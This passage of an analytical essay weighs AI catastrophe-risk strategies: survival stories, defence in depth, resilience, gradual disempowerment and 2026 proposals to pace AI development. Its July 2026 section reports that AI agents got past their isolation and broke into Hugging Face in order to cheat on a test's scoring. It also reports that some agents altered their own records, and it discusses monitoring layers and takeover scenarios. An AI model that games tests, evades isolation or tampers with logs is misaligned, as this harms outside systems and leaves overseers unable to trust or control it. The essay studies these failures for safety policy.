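4. **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to.

Humanity needs only one of the four stories to come true. If each has an independent 50% chance, the chance that all four fail is about 6% (0.5⁴). If each has a 90% chance, the chance that all four fail drops to 0.01%.

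Cappelen and colleagues say that the challenges facing each story are structurally independent, but the chances of success may not be. Rapid AI progress, for example, would make a plateau less likely and leave less time for a ban, alignment research or better oversight. Suppose the world is equally likely to be an easy one, in which each story has an 80% chance of success, or a hard one, in which each has a 20% chance. Each story's overall chance is 50%, but the chance that all four fail is 21%, compared with 6% if they were independent. Dependence can also help, since an alarming failure of alignment might persuade governments to impose a ban they would otherwise have rejected.

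Rory Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, argues that Cappelen and colleagues make the alignment story look weaker than it is. They expect AIs to have goals that conflict with those of some people. Svarc replies that countries have conflicting goals too, and that this does not by itself lead to human extinction. Cappelen and colleagues also argue that AIs with almost any goal would want power. Svarc replies that an AI could want some power without wanting so much that it would destroy humanity to get it. A parent, for example, needs some money and influence to look after a child, but does not always benefit from having more.

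Svarc also questions their evidence against training on human feedback. Half the failures in one list they cite predate the technique. In another of their sources, researchers deliberately constructed many of the examples and warned that these gave little indication of how common the problem was.

Svarc praises the four-part classification and shows that the case against alignment has gaps, but does not show that alignment will probably succeed. Better evidence about how AIs behave has also appeared since Cappelen and colleagues wrote.

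### What failed in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of how well they could attack computer systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to find out how the test would be scored so that they could cheat.

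Several layers that should have prevented this were weak or missing, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Layer | What happened |
|---|---|
| Training | Some training had rewarded models for cheating |
| Isolation | OpenAI had tested it, but the agents got past it |
| Protections used in public products | OpenAI had not applied them to these tests |
| Monitoring of the agents' reasoning | It was not running on these tests |
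| Staff response | People noticed warning signs weeks earlier but did not stop the tests |

The failures of the third and fourth layers had a common cause. OpenAI gave its internal tests less protection than its public products because it wanted to know what its models could do, and safeguards can hide that. As a result, testing, which is itself a safety layer, had fewer of the other layers in place.

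The staff response failed more than once. An internal team saw some of the forbidden activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported.

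The incident is also evidence that layers can help when a company uses them. In later experiments, the protections from OpenAI's public products reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but this claim deserves some caution because the company improved its monitoring using what it had learned from the incident. Some agents had also altered small parts of their own records, and monitoring is less useful if records are unreliable.

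METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and mostly studied one week of activity. They had so much material to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their figures are therefore better evidence of the incident's scale than of every agent's motives. One incident also cannot show how often the layers would fail together.

### Resilience and the single chokepoint

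Most of the layers that failed in July belonged to one company. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want more of the protection to be outside AI companies. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly, but over decades. They see AI as a tool that people can control without drastic policies. They recommend guarding against catastrophic risks through *resilience*, a society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. They warn that policies designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

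Their later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argues that efforts to stop dangerous AI from spreading are brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, the whole defence could fail. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* adds that users can trick protected models into misbehaving and that thieves might steal the weights.

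Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is computer security. For years, free automated tools have found software flaws at a scale no human could match. Governments did not ban these tools, and defenders used them too, with the advantage of better access to their own systems. Companies also paid people to report flaws. Governments could defend against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures would work whether or not the attacker had used AI.

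The comparison with older security tools is only partly reassuring, since teenagers brought down some of the largest websites before defences improved. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this and expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk again. They admit that resilience needs many decision-makers to work together, and that the American government is bad at this and has so far done little.

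The Oakland jobs programme failed for a similar reason, but it depended on every one of its agreements, whereas resilience work helps even when it is only partly done. If 50 hospitals improve their security and 50 do not, the first 50 are still safer.

Kapoor and Narayanan say that restrictions on leading models gain only a few months, because freely available models soon catch up. This is a good argument against one country restricting its own companies. It is weaker against a treaty that halts development worldwide, because the leading models would stop improving and developers of free models could not legally train anything better. The treaty's supporters would still have to deal with better algorithms, the kind of breakthrough that worries Kapoor and Narayanan.

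By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had given more weight to rapid progress. Their paper *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) sorts opinions by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. Kapoor and his coauthors think many AI executives, and some of the industry's strongest critics, see the power and overlook the obstacles, while other people see the obstacles but want to keep existing institutions as they are. They find too little work that takes both the power and the obstacles seriously, and they call this combination the missing quadrant.

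They now expect AI to keep improving quickly and want to measure how close it is to recursive self-improvement. But they see a growing gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. They describe alignment as only one part of a broad set of defences and say resilience is the most neglected part.

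### Accidents that nobody survives

Defence in depth has worked well in aviation partly because airlines make millions of flights a year and investigators can study each crash and near miss. AI developers have far less to learn from. To be 95% confident that a set of safeguards fails less than once in a thousand attempts, testers would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. They would also have to assume that the next model will behave like the last one.

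Resilience has a more basic limit. David Krueger (2026) argues in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. AI Futures Project raises a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, predicting that recursive self-improvement will begin within 2 to 10 years and produce AI capable enough to overcome the limits Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

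Supporters of resilience can answer that it might also help prevent extinction. An AI trying to take over would need computers, money and physical equipment, and it would have more trouble getting them if networks were secure and laboratories well guarded. These defenses are useful against an AI somewhat more capable than human hackers, but perhaps not against one far more capable than anyone else.

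The July incident fits both views. It was survivable, and OpenAI strengthened several layers because of it. But in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. A plan that depends on learning from accidents works only if there are more of them and they stay small.

### When everyone is responsible

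People may also take less care when there are several layers, because they expect someone else to catch the problem. Suppose one careful inspector misses 10% of faults. Two such inspectors working independently would together miss only 1%. But if each relaxes and starts to miss 30%, together they miss 9%, which is barely better than one careful inspector alone.

The political scientist Scott Sagan made this argument about nuclear security in 2004, and added that extra safeguards can themselves cause accidents. In 1966 some of the fuel melted in the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit because a metal plate that engineers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant.

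Responsibility was also unclear in OpenAI's case, since different people saw different warning signs and nobody put them together in time. The company has since promised clearer rules about which teams must respond, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible change because the activity no longer continues by default when nobody makes a decision. It still depends on staff being willing to interrupt expensive work, and outside evaluators could help by checking whether they do.

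Responsibility can be clearer with a single decisive measure than with layers. If a compute treaty failed, everyone would know which council had been in charge. If six layers run by companies, regulators and hospitals failed, each organization could plausibly blame the others. A government can reduce this problem by making one office answerable for how the layers work together, though that office could then become a common cause of failure.

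### A loss that sets off no alarm

All the layers described so far are meant to stop or limit an event, such as an attack or an escape. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future without any such event.

They start by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well now, partly because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and partly because these systems need people. Laine and Drago's intelligence curse starts from the same dependence. If AI does more of the work, both kinds of influence weaken. A company that insisted on human decisions would lose business to one that did not, so each decision handed to AI could make sense to whoever handed it over.

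Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the economy, the state and culture normally keep each other in check, and that these checks could weaken together. Voters might want the state to protect their jobs, but companies that grew rich from AI could use their money to influence both politicians and public opinion. If these three systems are slices in the Swiss cheese model, they share a cause of failure, which is that all of them would depend less on people.

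Ordinary statistics might not reveal the problem. In the milder version, the economy grows quickly and people live comfortably, perhaps on a basic income, while AI systems make more and more decisions. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, until many people cannot afford necessities even though the economy is rich. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

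Their account depends on several conditions holding for a long time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while companies still needed many human workers, people would keep much of their influence. Voters might also react well before losing it, since job losses are easy to notice even if a loss of influence is not.

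If there is no single event to prevent, developers can do only part of the work of reducing risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of it would have to be done downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can meet their needs. Narayanan and Kapoor have moved toward a similar view, writing in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they should have been clearer about the role of resilience against diffuse risks as well as catastrophes.

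Governments could also design an alarm for slow changes. Suppose they track a measure of human influence, such as the share of important decisions that people still make, and it falls by 2% a year. An alarm that goes off when the measure drops by more than 5% in a year would never go off, even though the measure would fall by 45% over 30 years. An alarm with the same threshold that compares each year with the starting level would go off in the third year. The government would still need to have agreed on a response, and by Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning, voters would lose a little power to insist on one with each year of delay.

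## The 2026 plans to slow AI in stages

In the second half of 2026, people inside the leading AI companies began to call for *pacing*, or slowing AI progress without stopping it. Their plans divide a worldwide slowdown into steps, starting with ones that a single company or country can take. If the early steps make later ones easier, the world could get some of the benefits of a treaty without agreeing on everything at once. But governments might take the easy steps and treat them as enough.

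### From an option to a plan

The first step was Anthropic's June call for the option of a slowdown. According to Quartz, co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, wrote the call and wanted a mechanism that developers and governments could use together.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked for the means to slow AI development rather than for a slowdown, so people who thought it was too early to slow down could also sign.

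In September, Amodei (2026) called for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

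Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then could do little to deceive people or attack computers, so studying them for dangerous behaviour was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

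This is a fairly good answer to people who ask what a pause is for. Pacing also avoids one problem with the treaty for a full stop, because researchers would keep getting newer models to study, but those models could be dangerous.

Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly supported the essay within days, according to 龙's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, a Chinese report on Amodei's CBS interview.

### Amodei's three steps

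Every leading AI company would embed outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, and give them roughly the same access as its own employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals and has since started working with embedded evaluators.

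In the CBS interview he also compared them to food inspectors. When the interviewer asked whether inspectors could keep up with such fast-changing technology, he replied that they could at least say what speed they could handle, which might help set a limit.

Giving evaluators access does not guarantee that the public will learn what they find, because a company can redact their evidence, as Anthropic did when METR studied its research.

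**Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this is legally difficult. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and a safety motive may not protect them. He therefore wants governments to join the talks.

**Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China, as far as inspectors could verify compliance. Amodei ranks the possible deals from narrow bans to a full pause. A narrow ban should be easier to negotiate because each government would give up less, but most of the race would continue unchanged.

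The steps don't have to happen strictly in this order. The United States would keep its chip export controls while it negotiated. This may complicate the talks, because China has long objected to the controls.

### The hotline and the accord

President Trump hosted China's leader, Xi Jinping, on a state visit in September. The White House then announced steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other, and Amodei (2026) welcomed it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. But on 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down calls to work more closely with China on safety, despite the progress at the summit.

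The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their own hotline in June 1963 and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than two months later. This precedent is encouraging, but the hotline probably did not cause the treaty. Both agreements followed from the Cuban Missile Crisis, which had frightened both governments the previous October.

On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general.) The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to four layers of control:

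1. Staff monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is not legally binding, although it mentions that governments might eventually turn the measures into law.

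It overlaps with Amodei's plan mainly in the outside checks. Even there, a company could hire an auditor for an occasional review without giving anyone employee-level access. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models.

The signatories and the White House also disagreed about what the accord was for. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as having achieved its goal. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing".

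Campaigners outside the government were asking for much more. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI.

### What Amodei added in November

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlined a law with five elements:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
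2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. **Pacing.** The government holds back models whose abilities have grown without matching improvements in safety and security.

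The government could block a company's internal use of a model as well as its public release. This matters because a model can speed up AI research, or escape, before its release.

Amodei also wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Companies that obeyed it could still be liable for harm they caused by carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but is much less satisfied with the plan as a whole.

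Anthropic took two steps of its own. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on making AI more capable. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the start moved from November to January, mainly to allow time for better security and alignment.

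*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that the delay was not a response to any security incident, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The announcement came less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading. A delay that might worry new investors is a more credible sign of caution than a speech, but outsiders, unlike embedded evaluators, cannot easily tell whether the company would have started in November anyway.

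### How much time the steps would gain

A waiting period before a company can use each new model delays progress by less than the length of the wait, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose the previous model makes research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it twice as fast. In a 14-day wait, the company gets through 21 days' worth of unaided research instead of 28. It can then make up the missing seven days' worth in 3.5 days with the new model.

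These small delays add up over many models, and each one also postpones later models. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated the total effect.

| Measure | Lifland: delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Lifland: delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock: delay to superintelligence |
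|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. A company that could use minor updates immediately would lose less time.

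Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. In Gould and Bostock's results, for waits of 14 to 60 days, each additional day delays superintelligence by about 1.9 days. If that rate held for longer waits, gaining one year would take a wait of about six months, and gaining two would take about a year. This rough extrapolation suggests that the proposed wait is several times too short to gain the time Amodei hoped for.

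A slowdown confined to the United States may also be too short. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so using up the whole lead would gain a year at most, the low end of what he wants. He answers that the United States can slow China by other means, and Mowshowitz lists three bills he supports for this purpose. One is the Chip Security Act, which was drafted to make exported AI chips reveal their location. Inspectors under a later treaty would need much the same information.

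### Too small a brake

The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when he ought to stop. After reading the second essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

He supposed that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic would no longer be able to stop AI. Even if all progress halted during each 14-day wait, people would gain only 84 days (6 × 14). Gould and Bostock's estimate, which assumes research continues, is less than half that.

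Amodei, however, presents the 14 days as an experiment and wants the law to require a much longer wait. Lifland thinks the plan falls far short but calls the experiment non-negligible and good practice for longer waits. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices too, such as moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety.

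Häggström's strongest objection is that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), a position that Scott Alexander has argued against and Mowshowitz has defended.

The fog comparison leaves out rival developers. If OpenAI and several Chinese companies are heading towards the same catastrophe, and any one of them could cause it for everyone, stopping one company gains little time. It might still persuade the other companies, or governments, that the danger is real. The case for stopping alone therefore depends on how rivals and governments would react, and nobody has tried it.

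Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop development if it no longer believed this. In the passages critics have quoted, neither essay names a test result that would change the company's mind, so it is hard to hold Anthropic to the promise.

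### Plan A: pause, then negotiate

The AI Futures Project would begin with the larger step, a pause in AI research. Lifland wants it as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. Governments would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, such as the group's *Plan A*. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would move to *Plan B*, resuming development as slowly as it could without losing to China while trying to slow China down.

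| | Amodei | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Opening move | Evaluators and a short wait at one company | A pause in AI research |
| Extra time needed | A year or two would help greatly | Many years |
| Deal with China | Worth pursuing | Probably necessary |
| Preferred brake | Holding back models that lack matching safety measures | Limits on the computing power used for AI research |
| If China refuses | Pace at home and keep the lead | Resume as slowly as the lead allows |

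The main disagreement is about how long alignment will take. If researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, a domestic slowdown might almost be enough. Lifland doubts they are that close, even with AI's help. He thinks they need many years, and the American lead is far too short to cover them.

The plans' preferred ways of slowing AI also require different kinds of judgement. An official has to decide whether a model is safe before holding back an unsafe one, and Lifland thinks disputes over such decisions are unavoidable because so little is known about assessing these risks. Enforcing a limit on research compute requires only counting chips and hours, but the limit would restrict harmless experiments along with dangerous ones, and better algorithms would gradually weaken it, as they would the limits in a treaty.

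Plan A's weakness is its timetable. MIRI estimates that an American pause might gain about six months, while the START treaty took nine years to negotiate. The pause might make negotiators act with more urgency, but China could also decide to wait and take the lead. Yudkowsky once predicted that people who called for a ban would not plan for its failure, but the AI Futures Project has done so with Plan B.

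### Who writes the rules

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few firms would write the rules for everyone. His objection has some basis, since the accord's six signatories agreed to meet and set the standards themselves. One of them, Nvidia, earns most of its money from chips that might go unsold in a slowdown.

Rules can also favour large companies without anyone intending it. If evaluators and audits cost $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 10% for one that earns $100 million.

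A law could avoid much of this by covering only the most capable models, which small companies rarely train. Amodei's proposal would also give final decisions to public agencies. But officials would still depend heavily on the companies for expertise, and companies that helped draft the rules would know best how to satisfy them.

Self-regulation by AI companies has a poor record. In 2023 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The third version, from February 2026, dropped that promise and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the industry. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first announce the change and judge that it does not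 meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Both companies were being realistic about competition, but a promise that lapses when a rival behaves badly is weakest when people most need its protection. The 14-day wait is also voluntary, and Anthropic could drop it for the same reason.

Amodei relies on competition to spread safety practices, in what he calls a *race to the top*. When people turn down other companies to join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell those companies why, and he says the companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but replies that Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence to stay influential, and that this makes its rivals hurry. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

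### Which steps lead to the next

| Step | How it could help the next one | How it could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | They can check whether a company obeys a speed limit | Companies cite them as proof that no limit is necessary |
| White House accord | Congress can turn familiar practices into law | Officials say the industry is already policing itself |
| 14-day wait | Companies learn how to run a longer one | The short wait becomes the standard |
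| Incident hotline | Officials get used to sharing bad news | Leaders point to it instead of negotiating limits |

The case for embedded evaluators is the strongest, because almost any later agreement would need them. A limit on a company's use of new models is nearly useless if nobody outside the company can see how it uses them. The accord is the most likely to become a substitute for a stronger law, because the president, who would have to sign that law, already describes self-policing as a success. The hotline had not led to anything further by early October, and the 14-day wait is too new to judge.

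A step is more likely to lead to further ones if it includes a way to tighten its rules. The ozone treaty let members vote for stricter limits that bound them all. The accord has no similar mechanism, but Amodei's proposed law would let an agency lengthen the waiting period without going back to Congress.

A proposal from earlier in November, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), includes tightening in its design. The legal minimum wait before internal deployment would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The developer would send an auditor a *hash*, a short code calculated from the model's exact weights, and could then use that model only for safety testing until the wait ended. The auditor could later use the hash to check that the company had not switched models. In an emergency, the auditor could release one model early to deal with a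 specific incident.

The wait should grow, annawang argues, because more capable models may have faults that short tests miss, such as problems that appear only in long tasks or when many agents work together. Developers could keep training the same model during the wait, because otherwise they would submit fewer versions for testing.

The schedule would matter as much as the mechanism. Raising the wait from 10 days to 90 would take four years if legislators added 10 days every six months, but only eight months if they added 10 days every month. Only the monthly schedule would reach 90 days before the end of 2027, by which time the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher.
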